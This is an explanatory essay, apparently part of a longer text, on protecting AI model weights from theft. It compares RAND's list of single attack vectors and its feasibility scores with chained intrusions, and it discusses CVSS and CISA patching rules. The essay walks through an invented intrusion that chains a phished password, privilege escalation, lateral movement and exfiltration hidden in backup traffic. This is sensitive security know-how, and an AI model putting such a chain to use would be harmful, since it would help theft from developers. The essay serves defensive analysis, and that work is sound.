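# Single attack vectors and chained intrusions in the security of AI developers

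## What is the difference between a list of attack vectors and a chained intrusion?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training is a long computation that adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so much of the work on the security of AI developers deals with how somebody might steal them. Analysts often list techniques, from stealing passwords to bribing staff, and judge each one. Intruders typically use several techniques together, and it is not obvious how much a company can learn about such attacks from a list.

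### What a thief gains, and what stands in the way

The main reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND (2024) wrote after interviewing about thirty security and AI experts. RAND concentrated on the weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, none of which a thief has to pay. To use the stolen copy, the thief needs the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

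A stolen weight file can be used at once, but other secrets are less immediately useful to a thief. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen training technique only helps somebody who has the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

Anyone who has the copy can also use the model without the safeguards that the developer builds around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this as its concern when it tightened its security in May 2025. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level of protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect models that can automate AI research to have great economic and geopolitical value, which also gives governments strong reasons to acquire them.

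The size of the file is an obstacle to all this. Developers of closed models rarely publish such figures, but an openly released model gives an idea. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says on its Kimi site that its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers). The download is about 1.56 terabytes in 96 parts, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), and the developer recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. The file size depends heavily on the number format. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* calculates that the same model would fill about 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

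To steal a model's weights, a thief has to reach them and then get terabytes of data out of the building or the network. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats the second step as harder than stealing customer records, because the weights are much larger and a partial copy is worth far less than a whole one.

A harder theft can still be quick. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte of ordinary traffic a day. A thief who could hide the weights in that traffic would need about one day. At the same rate, the published K3 files would take a day and a half, and a 16-bit copy would take five or six days. If the defender can slow the theft so that it takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of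 it.

Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a large transfer stands out and security staff can block it. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds when an intruder has got past the other defences unnoticed.

### The vocabulary

An attack vector is one technique that brings an attacker closer to the target, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw, for instance to run commands on somebody else's machine. A zero-day is a software vulnerability that the vendor does not know of or has not yet fixed; the name refers to the "zero days" the vendor has had to respond. An insider is a person who misuses their legitimate access to the organisation.

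The remaining terms describe what happens after the first entry. Privilege escalation means starting with an account that has few rights and gaining more on the same system. Lateral movement means moving from one machine or account inside a network to another. Exfiltration means transferring data out of the organisation to a place the attacker controls.

RAND's 2024 list contains 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from out-of-date software and guessed passwords to extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover. Experts rated how feasible each vector is for different attackers on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND wanted the list to show readers without a background in hacking how many different things need protection. It also stresses that vectors from separate categories can often serve as independent paths to the weights. A company may have excellent defences against malicious code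 and still have its weights stolen from a second, poorly guarded copy. A list is a decent way to find such gaps, which matter because money spent on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

RAND's 2024 report acknowledges that rating vectors in isolation leaves out an attacker's skill at chaining them, and it treats explicit analysis of that skill as out of scope. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the list to 44 vectors for research know-how, write that these are "individual techniques, not complete operations", and that a real campaign will typically chain several from different categories, in sequence or in parallel.

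### One intrusion, told twice

Suppose a security team at an invented AI company has reviewed its systems and written down four weaknesses:

1. **Stolen password.** A deceptive email could persuade an employee to give up a password. The password opens that employee's mail and one shared internal machine.
2. **Out-of-date software.** The shared machine runs a program with a known flaw. Anybody already logged in there could use it to gain an administrator's rights.
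3. **Overpowered service account.** An account that automatic jobs use to move files between servers can also open the storage that holds the weights.
4. **Unlimited outbound link.** A connection to an outside backup supplier carries large volumes every night, and nobody has set a ceiling on it.

The four entries are not very alarming when read as a list. The stolen password is a common problem with limited consequences, since the employee has no access to the weights. The out-of-date program looks minor because no outsider can reach it. The service account is a housekeeping issue, as only administrators can see its credentials. The backup link is not a break-in. The team could sort the entries by cost, department or alphabet without changing the information in the list.

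An attacker can chain the same four weaknesses into one intrusion. The attacker obtains the password and logs in to the shared machine. The flaw in the out-of-date program requires this login, so the attacker can now use it to become an administrator there (privilege escalation). An administrator can see the service account's credentials, which the attacker uses to reach the storage server and open the weights (lateral movement). The storage server already sends data to the backup supplier every night, so the attacker adds the weights to that traffic and collects them from the supplier's side (exfiltration).

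In a chained intrusion, each step supplies the access that the next one needs. The list did not show this dependence, though the individual weaknesses are the same. The flaw in the program was minor only as long as nobody had a stolen password, and the service account was safe only as long as nobody became an administrator. The order of the steps therefore matters in a chain, and the seriousness of a weakness depends on what an attacker can do before and after it.

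The attacker in the example needs all four steps to work, and each one is another chance for somebody to notice. If the company updates the program or limits traffic on the backup link, the intrusion fails. But attackers can sometimes replace a blocked step with another. If the company instead requires a physical key at login, the stolen password becomes useless, but a bribed employee with a legitimate login can start from the same machine, and the rest of the intrusion runs as before. That version would be a blended intrusion, which is a chain that combines at least two of three methods (insiders, physical access and remote hacking). The stolen password and the bribed employee begin two different routes. A route is any complete path from an attacker's starting position to a copy of the weights outside the company. A list of attack vectors would include the password and the employee as unrelated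 entries, perhaps handled by different departments, without showing that both lead to the same weak machine.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

Whether an attacker can build such a chain depends largely on people, time and money. RAND uses these resources to sort attacking operations into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each class includes the abilities of those below it. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The table follows the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them. Its figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

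| Class | Typical operations | People | Time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic professional efforts |
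| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most such standard operations |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

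The classes describe operations, so one government can appear in more than one row. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they give the highest priority. OC3 includes attackers as different as a disgruntled senior researcher and a criminal syndicate. The researcher has far less money and skill but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

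An OC1 attacker has a few days and no existing access, which leaves little room for a long sequence of steps. An OC4 operation has a year and 100 people, including specialists in hacking, recruiting human sources and physical operations. It can also call on state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications. Such a team has the means and time to combine categories of attack that appear separately in a list.

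RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to stop their opponents, but says only that one could plausibly claim this for SL5. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach for the time being. Thiergart and colleagues want to give developers the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic aimed its May 2025 controls primarily at sophisticated attackers outside government, who correspond roughly to the criminal groups in OC3.

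RAND's experts also considered how protective measures interact, so the security levels are more than a list of vectors with a remedy beside each. From SL3 upwards, RAND tells developers to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access or ability. It also calls for independent layers of security, so that one can fail without exposing the weights: two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. These requirements address combinations of vectors, at least in spirit, but they came from expert judgement, not from an analysis of which vectors make which others possible. A company cannot tell from the number of layers alone whether one stolen administrator account would defeat two of them.

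Security specialists have three established ways to represent how attack steps combine. A kill chain models an intrusion as an ordered series of phases, from first research to final objective. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into sub-goals joined by AND, where the attacker needs all of them, or OR, where any one is enough. An attack graph is a network of states or conditions, linked by attack steps, that shows every modelled route to a target.

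A developer that works through RAND's 38 attack vectors one at a time, reducing the risk from each to a level it can accept, will be safer. Does that protection still hold against an attacker who combines vectors and replaces any step that fails with another?

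## What does a single-vector feasibility score measure?

Whether protection built one vector at a time holds against a combination depends partly on what each vector's ratings describe. RAND gave each of its 38 attack vectors five feasibility scores, one for each class of attacker. The scores are defined more narrowly than a ranking of how dangerous the techniques are, and the definition is odd in a few places. For example, a score describes an attack on a company with fairly basic security, and it already includes part of an attack chain.

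### Where the scores come from

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable models), and eight of those worked in security. Six were national security officials who specialise in information security, and six were prominent figures from the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies and two specialists in insider threats.

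The list came from these interviews and from published literature. RAND kept a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It also kept some vectors without public evidence, either because several experts testified that attackers had used them in secret or because most of the experts who commented thought they were new but likely. RAND kept several AI-specific vectors for this last reason.

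The experts first estimated the scores, then commented on a tentative table, and finally debated it at in-person workshops. Most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. A score that nobody challenged may therefore rest on few opinions. Some experts offered ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers, so RAND could not calculate a true average and describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion.

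RAND also overruled experts when known cases contradicted them, for instance when an expert called a vector infeasible for a class of attackers who had already used it several times. This mainly corrects experts who underestimate attackers, because a lack of known cases doesn't show that a vector is infeasible.

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing credentials. They differed widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence (recruiting and manipulating people), and they agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Most agreed that the AI-specific vectors were highly uncertain. The scores are therefore least certain for well-resourced attackers who combine hacking with spies and break-ins, who are also the most likely to attempt a blended intrusion. The table doesn't show this uncertainty, because every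 cell has a single digit.

### What counts as a success

RAND gave the experts a set of definitions so that they would all answer the same question. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. These probabilities are for a single operation. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher across many operations of the same class.

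The score is for an attack on an average technology company with only widely available protections, roughly SL1. The company requires a second proof of identity at login, buys commercial security software, gives new staff some basic training and updates its software moderately often. It does not have to keep model weights off employees' own machines, a requirement that starts at SL2. A score of 5 therefore does not predict how feasible the attack would be against a leading AI developer, whose defences may be much better.

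The exception is a vector that exists to defeat a particular defence, where the experts had to assume that the victim has that defence. RAND's example is breaking into physically protected hardware. The same presumably applies to attacks on air-gapped networks (those with no connection to the outside world), which score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 across the five classes. Two vectors can therefore have the same score even though the experts assumed different defences for each.

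RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal the weights, even if other vectors are needed to finish the theft. A flaw that only lets the attacker run code on an arbitrary company device, with no useful permissions, does not count. In the invented company of the previous section, the stolen password would count because it opens the shared machine.

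Social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away access or information, scores 5 for OC3. This means the operation has an over 80 per cent chance of gaining something useful from it, though not necessarily the company's weights. The score does not depend on how useful the gain is, so getting into a shared machine and getting into the weight storage would each count as one success.

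The probability also combines three conditions. The weakness must exist at the target, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk. RAND's second condition includes any other attacks that have to come first. For example, the vector "expanding illegitimate access", which covers privilege escalation and scores 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5, requires the attacker to have some access already. Its score of 5 for OC3 must therefore mean that such an operation is very likely to gain access and then expand it. This is one reason not to multiply scores together as if they were separate steps.

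So the scores include some chaining, but it is hard to use because the published number does not identify which first step each expert assumed. One expert may have pictured a deceptive email, and another a password bought from criminals. A company that makes deceptive emails useless therefore cannot tell how far its score for privilege escalation should fall.

Attackers' willingness creates a different problem because it can change faster than their ability. Military takeover of a facility scores 1 for every class except OC5, where it scores 2. The most capable states could presumably seize an office building if they wanted to, so the low score must be due in large part to their reluctance. If a government came to see a model as decisive for its security, the correct score might rise without any change in military technique.

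RAND's definition of the attacker is not entirely consistent. In the note under its table, RAND describes "a single arbitrary actor" from the class, but elsewhere it defines the scores as representing whichever member of the class is most capable of each attack. Under the second definition, the OC3 column does not describe any one real attacker, because the score in one row may be based on a disgruntled researcher and the score in the next on a criminal syndicate. Anyone building a chain from OC3 scores would have to check that one attacker could perform all the steps.

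The scores estimate feasibility as of 2024. RAND marked seven vectors whose nature it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors.

### From a score to a requirement

RAND used the scores to help decide which protective measures belong in which security level. A measure against a vector is introduced at the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 on that vector. A score above 1 means that one operation has more than a 20 per cent chance of success. Each of the five vectors below first scores above 1 at a different class of attacker.

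| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level at which the rule calls for a measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw that has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement (getting the attacker's own agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
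| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Of the 38 vectors, 10 score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, the first class that includes insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Nine vectors score 1 for the first three classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND counts eight in its text.

The benchmarks, RAND's descriptions of a system that meets each level, show the effect of the rule. An insider threat programme, with background checks and training in reporting suspicious behaviour, first appears at SL3, where bribery becomes feasible. Investor vetting first appears at SL4. It corresponds to organisational leverage, the use of investments or business ties to force access, whose feasibility score rises from 1 for OC3 to 3 for OC4. Some measures appear early and become stricter. RAND asks for "moderately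 frequent" software updates at SL1, "frequent" ones at SL2 and "very frequent" ones at SL3.

The rule is a coarse filter. RAND describes vectors with a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but that score covers chances of success up to one in five, which is a lot for an attack on something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule also treats a score of 2 the same as a score of 5. It determines only whether a measure belongs in a level, so a company has to work out for itself which measures to fund first.

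A larger limitation is that all the scores assume a victim at about SL1, apart from the specific defences that certain vectors presuppose. RAND published no scores for an OC4 operation against a company that has implemented SL4. Its statement that SL4 would likely stop most such operations therefore comes from the experts' judgement of the SL4 measures as a whole and cannot be calculated from the scores.

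RAND acknowledges that the benchmarks are "informed by additional expert insights rather than directly implied" by the earlier steps, and that it also considered how measures interact and where one should back up another. The zero-day row illustrates how loose the connection is. Individual zero-days cross the threshold at OC2, but the requirement for independent layers of security, which RAND justifies by an attacker's occasional access to zero-days, begins only at SL3.

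The experts also disagreed much more about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some believed that the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every class of attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for OC5. A benchmark somewhere between these positions is a compromise rather than a measured threshold.

### What the scores leave out

The scores leave out an attacker's skill at chaining vectors and the parts of an intrusion that do not directly advance the attacker towards the weights. RAND says both still influence the security levels indirectly, through the assessments and recommendations of the people it interviewed.

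This reply is partly reasonable, because the interviewees included national security officials and people who defend AI companies for a living, and they hardly think of intrusions as single events. But a reader cannot trace a requirement back to the combination of attack vectors that prompted it, or check whether the experts considered a particular combination, such as a bribed technician who plugs in a device for a hacking team abroad.

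RAND also lists reasons why its assessment may be too low even for single vectors. Security experts probably do not know all the vectors that states use. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of detected attacks would miss most of them. Estimates based on the market price of an exploit can also mislead, because a state that already has the tools pays much less for each further use. Most of the analysis assumes the attacker is a foreign government. A company would have a significantly harder time defending itself against its own government if that government were willing to use its powers at home.

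The choice of victim causes an error in the opposite direction, since a developer with good security will be harder to attack than the average technology company. These errors do not simply cancel, because better security lowers the chance of success for the vectors it addresses, but an unknown vector may bypass it entirely.

### Two independent layers

RAND deals with combinations most clearly in its requirement for independent security layers, which starts with two layers at SL3. It defines these as layers that the security team believes would each remain secure "even if all other layers are completely undermined". Encryption and a restricted network, for instance, would count as a single layer if the same administrator account controlled both, because an attacker with that account could switch off one after the other.

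RAND also describes how to test this. Reviewers examine each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system's security as having failed, even if the other layer holds. A company whose second defence stopped the testers must therefore still repair the first, because a zero-day may defeat the second next time.

RAND wants the outside test team at SL3 to have the system's design and code, employee credentials, and any further access that lets it examine a different part of the system. The team can then start from behind the first layer, where an attacker would be after chaining several vectors to get past it. The company learns what would happen next without having to guess how the attacker got there.

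This requirement works even against combinations nobody has thought of, because a company can ask whether the weights would survive the complete loss of one defence without listing possible chains. However, the layers protect only what lies behind them, so they do not protect a copy of the weights that a researcher has left on a server outside both. The requirement also relies on what the security team "believes" about the layers' independence, and the team may overlook a shared dependency, such as a supplier that services both layers.

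RAND asks for more layers at SL4 because it expects attackers at that level to have many zero-days, and for still more at SL5 because attackers there can produce zero-days and unexpected solutions "at a high pace". It gives no calculation for the number of layers it chose. A company can learn from these numbers how much redundancy the experts wanted, but not where on the routes to the weights the layers should go.

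### The 2026 list for research know-how

Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method to research know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. They describe 38 of their 44 vectors as inherited and six as new. Most of the new ones target information that people can see, hear or remember, for example by reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, drawing out secrets in a friendly conversation, or hiring former employees for what they know. The inherited 38 differ slightly from the original 38: they add seduction and front companies, and drop password cracking and model distillation (training a new model on another model's answers).

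To be included in the list, a vector has to meet five criteria: it must advance the attacker directly, be feasible, require protective measures distinct from those for other vectors, differ from its 2024 version or need changes to it, and be clearly distinguishable to a security professional. The requirement for distinct measures makes sense in a guide for defenders, but it makes combinations harder to include. A chain of two vectors already in the list, each with its own measures, would be unlikely to qualify.

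The comparison between the two reports shows how much a vector's importance depends on its place in an attack. An attacker can't steal terabytes of weights by eavesdropping. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard visual and audio surveillance as relevant to weight theft only as one step in a far more complicated operation. The same surveillance can be enough on its own to steal an insight, since a short conversation may contain the idea.

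The scores are harder to compare, even though both reports use a scale from 1 to 5. For the 2026 report, 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately, answered yes or no on whether a vector was feasible. The researchers combined the answers and converted the result to the five-point scale. The conversion probably follows the share of experts who said yes. If so, the score measures agreement more than probability. For example, if every expert gave an attack a 30 per cent chance and considered that feasible, the attack would score 2 on the 2024 scale and 5 on the 2026 scale.

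This is difficult to settle from the publication. In another chapter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the experts rated each vector from 1 to 5 by the same method as in 2024, and refer readers to an appendix for the full scores. But that appendix is about compartmentalisation (dividing secrets among separate groups), and the list of tables contains no table of scores.

The difference matters for interpreting their finding that compromises of the software supply chain, such as malicious code slipped into a free software package, scored highly for attackers of every class. In 2024, attacks through code that a company builds into its own software scored only 1 for amateurs (OC1). Amateurs may have become more dangerous since then, but the later report deals with a different asset and may use the scale differently, so the two scores do not establish a trend.

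The newer method improves on the 2024 scores by having experts also rate how well each vector can be mitigated, which brings the defender into the assessment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then calculated "gap scores", which compare the attacker's perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defence, and used them to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. But they still score each vector separately, even though they expect real campaigns to chain vectors from several categories.

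### What a list does well

The lists are still useful, because a company that wants to protect its weights first has to know what could go wrong, and specialists tend to know their own field best. RAND found that even some senior security experts were unfamiliar with certain offensive tools or presumed them infeasible. As one example of how accessible attacks have become, it cites a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device. A career network security specialist may well not have thought of the cable, and would then also leave it out of an attack graph. Methods that model combinations of attacks therefore need a good list to start from.

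The lists also give people with different backgrounds a common language. RAND considered organising its vectors by MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, but decided against it partly to spare outsiders unnecessary terminology. Lawyers have since used RAND's categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, goes through all nine one by one. Others also use the security levels, and Thiergart and colleagues named their draft standard after SL5.

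A board member or regulator can more easily ask "what do we do about bribery?" than ask about a route through a network. The feasibility scores roughly indicate which attackers make the question urgent. They can support a decision to start protecting against a vector, but they are too coarse to show that a company has reduced the risk from it to an acceptable level.

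## Do one-at-a-time ratings understate the risk of combined routes?

A company can score low on every attack vector and still face a considerable risk of having its model weights stolen. Attackers can choose among several vectors at each stage and try again after a failure, and one success can make the next step easier. But a chained intrusion needs all of its steps to work, so it is less likely than any of them alone. One-at-a-time ratings can therefore understate or overstate the risk.

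### A three-stage example

Suppose that stealing a hypothetical company's weights takes three stages: getting into the network, reaching the weights and copying them out. The attacker has two vectors for each stage. Each vector's probability of success, once the attacker has reached its stage, is 0.2 for the first stage, 0.3 for the second and 0.25 for the third. RAND's scores, by contrast, already include any earlier attacks that a vector depends on.

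An attacker who tries only one vector at each stage needs all three to work. If the vectors are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, the chance that all three work is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 1.5 per cent. A company that used the 0.3 as the chance of theft would overestimate the risk from this chain twentyfold.

An attacker who can fall back on the other vector does better, because a stage then fails only if both vectors fail. The chance that both fail to get the attacker in is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of getting in is 0.36.

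| Stage | One fixed vector | Either of two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.20 | 1 − 0.80² = 0.36 |
| Reaching the weights | 0.30 | 1 − 0.70² = 0.51 |
| Copying them out | 0.25 | 1 − 0.75² = 0.44 |
| All three stages | 0.015 | 0.080 |

The chance of theft rises from 1.5 to 8.0 per cent because the attacker now has eight possible chains (2 × 2 × 2), although no single vector has become more effective. This is lower than the 12 per cent found by adding up the chances of each chain. Many of the chains share steps, so several of them often work at the same time, and the sum counts those cases more than once.

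Repetition has a larger effect. If one campaign succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent campaigns succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten campaigns, that probability is 14 per cent with the fixed chain and 57 per cent when the attacker can choose vectors freely.

Finally, success at one stage can make the next easier. Suppose getting in also gives the attacker an administrator's login, which raises the chance of reaching the weights from 0.51 to 0.9. One campaign then succeeds with probability 0.36 × 0.9 × 0.44, or about 14 per cent. Even a login that made the second stage certain to succeed could not raise this above 16 per cent, because the attacker still has to get in and copy the weights out.

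| Attacker | One campaign | Ten independent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed chain | 1.5% | 14% |
| Free choice at each stage | 8.0% | 57% |
| Free choice, and entry yields an administrator's login | 14% | 78% |

The calculation for ten campaigns assumes that the attacker starts from nothing each time. An intruder who keeps a position inside the network needs to repeat only the stage that failed. With a free choice of vectors, three complete campaigns have a 22 per cent chance of at least one success. If the attacker can instead try each stage up to three times without losing earlier gains, the chance is 54 per cent. A company's risk therefore depends heavily on whether it removes an intruder completely after a failed attempt.

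RAND's lowest score, 1, covers chances of up to 20 per cent, so companies that score 1 on every vector can face very different combined risks. If each of the six vectors in the example had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at its stage, the same arithmetic gives a single campaign a 4.7 per cent chance of success, and ten campaigns a 38 per cent chance of at least one success. If each vector had a 5 per cent chance, the figure for ten campaigns would be less than 1 per cent.

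### Where the independence assumptions fail

These figures treat the two vectors at each stage as independent, but often they are not. A physical key required at login, for instance, would defeat both a password stolen by email and a guessed one. If the two vectors always succeed or fail together, the second vector adds nothing and the chance of theft stays at 1.5 per cent. If they never both succeed, their chances add up to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 for the three stages, and the chance of theft is 12 per cent. The 8.0 per cent estimate lies between these limits.

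The example also assumes that a failed vector has no consequences for the attacker, but a failure can alert the company. If half of all first failures at a stage ended the campaign, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 8.0 to 3.9 per cent.

Success at one stage may also be evidence about the next, even if it gives the attacker no new access. A company that neglects its software updates probably neglects other security measures too. Suppose that half of all companies are careless and half are careful, and that an attacker's chance of success at every stage is 50 per cent above the average at the careless companies and 50 per cent below it at the careful ones. The average chance at each stage is the same as before, but the fixed chain now succeeds 2.6 per cent of the time instead of 1.5. Multiplying average scores understates the risk here, because most of the successful thefts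 happen at the careless companies.

Independence is hardest to defend for repeated campaigns against one company. RAND's probability includes the chance that the target has the weakness at all, and ten campaigns against the same company in one month will mostly meet the same weaknesses. If success depended entirely on such fixed facts, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds would be 8.0 per cent, the same as for a single campaign, instead of 57 per cent. The true figure for a single company presumably lies somewhere between. Earlier campaigns can also affect later ones, since the company may repair weaknesses it notices and the attacker may drop methods that failed. The formula is better suited to estimating the chance that at least one of ten unrelated companies loses its weights when each is attacked once.

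### Do RAND's scores already cover this?

A vector can score 1 and still be very dangerous once another vector has succeeded. Suppose a technique for gaining administrator rights works only from inside the network, where it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting in. The technique then succeeds in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of operations and scores 1. For an attacker who is already inside, it would score 5.

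RAND could reply that its scores already count the prerequisites, so 18 per cent is correct. This is a good reply to the objection that the scores ignore chaining altogether, because before an attack begins, 18 per cent is the chance that this technique will contribute to it.

The reply is weaker when a company uses the scores to choose its defences. If the attacker has two independent entry routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, the technique succeeds in 0.36 × 0.9 = 32 per cent of operations and scores 2. RAND's rule calls for a protective measure when a score exceeds 1. Whether a company guards against this technique would therefore depend on how many entry routes the experts had in mind, which RAND did not record.

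Attackers may also get the prerequisite from someone outside the operation. An amateur who buys a working login from a criminal, or receives one from an angry employee, skips the step that kept the score low. RAND partly accounts for this by telling companies at SL3 and above to assume that attackers have unexpected access. Those companies would need to know the chance of success given that access, which RAND's table does not include.

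The scores also leave out alternative vectors and repeated attempts, since each one rates a single vector in a single operation. Even if the scores are accurate, a company can't tell from them how likely it is to lose its weights over several years.

### How software scoring treats chains

The arithmetic so far uses invented numbers. Software security has a much older system for rating flaws one at a time, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and researchers have compared its ratings with real attacks. CVSS scores each flaw from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 rated "high" and 9.0 or above "critical".

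According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score measures the severity of a flaw and should not be used alone to assess risk. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the system, built the current scale by having experts compare 270 groups of possible ratings with each other. It then ranked the groups with the method used to rank chess players. A score therefore shows where a flaw falls in an order of severity, so a flaw scored 8 is not twice as likely to let an attacker in as one scored 4. Researchers still often convert the scores into probabilities for their models.

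FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual flaws, and tells analysts to count only the damage they are confident an attacker can do. In one of its examples, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anybody who sends it a certain request. The analyst should count only the loss of the password, because it is not known whether the attacker has anywhere to use it. This is sensible for a score that has to apply to every owner of the software. But at a company with a login page that accepts the password, the score leaves out the most important consequence, which is that the attacker can log in as the administrator.

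For chains, FIRST offers some guidance, although it is not a formal part of the system. Its example joins two flaws:

- Flaw A gives an attacker extensive control of a machine, but only if the attacker already has an ordinary account there.
- Flaw B lets a stranger run code on the machine from a distance, with little damage, if a user does something to help the attack along.

Suppose flaw A does serious damage but requires access that a remote attacker lacks, and the attacker can get that access by exploiting a less damaging flaw, B. FIRST allows an analyst to rate the chain using B's ease of attack and A's damage. The rating then describes a remote attack that does serious damage, which would not be true of either flaw alone.

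This rule works well when one successful exploit makes another possible. However, it doesn't lower the score to reflect the need to exploit both flaws, or raise it if five other flaws could replace B. It therefore measures the chain's severity, but not its likelihood. FIRST also relies on the analyst to discover the chain before scoring it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets patching rules for civilian federal agencies, concluded that attackers were exploiting the gap between individual ratings and combined risk. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) states that some of the most widespread and devastating attacks included several flaws rated "high", "medium" or even "low". Attackers use a minor flaw to gain a foothold, then use further flaws to increase their access rights step by step. CISA said it would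 look for flaws that attackers could chain and press for early repairs.

CISA's example is weaker than its general claim. In 2021 attackers chained four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, and all four were later rated "high". This shows that a devastating attack doesn't need a "critical" flaw, but it isn't an example of a chain of moderate ones. A "high" rating also gave little warning at the time, because more than half of the new flaws that CISA counted for 2020 (10,342 of 18,358) were rated "high" or "critical".

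CISA responded by no longer relying on severity. Its *BOD 22-01*, a binding directive, ordered federal agencies to repair the flaws in a catalogue of those that attackers were known to have used, which made up less than 4 per cent of all known flaws. The catalogue takes some account of chaining without modelling it, because a less severe flaw qualifies once there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, whatever its place in the chain. But that evidence comes only after the flaw has been exploited, so agencies cannot use the catalogue to anticipate a new combination.

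In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced this directive with one that sets repair deadlines by four factors: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to decide which flaws to fix first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1 per cent of the flaws needed repair within three days and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade.

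Under the new rule, agencies still assess one flaw on one machine at a time. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objects that the rule leaves out whether the machine lies on a path to powerful accounts. Greene has a commercial interest, because BeyondTrust sells products for controlling such accounts, but his objection is correct. The out-of-date program in the first section's invented company runs on an internal machine that outsiders cannot reach. The three-day deadline would not apply to its flaw unless the flaw was already in the catalogue, even though the whole intrusion depends on it.

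### What tests of the scores found

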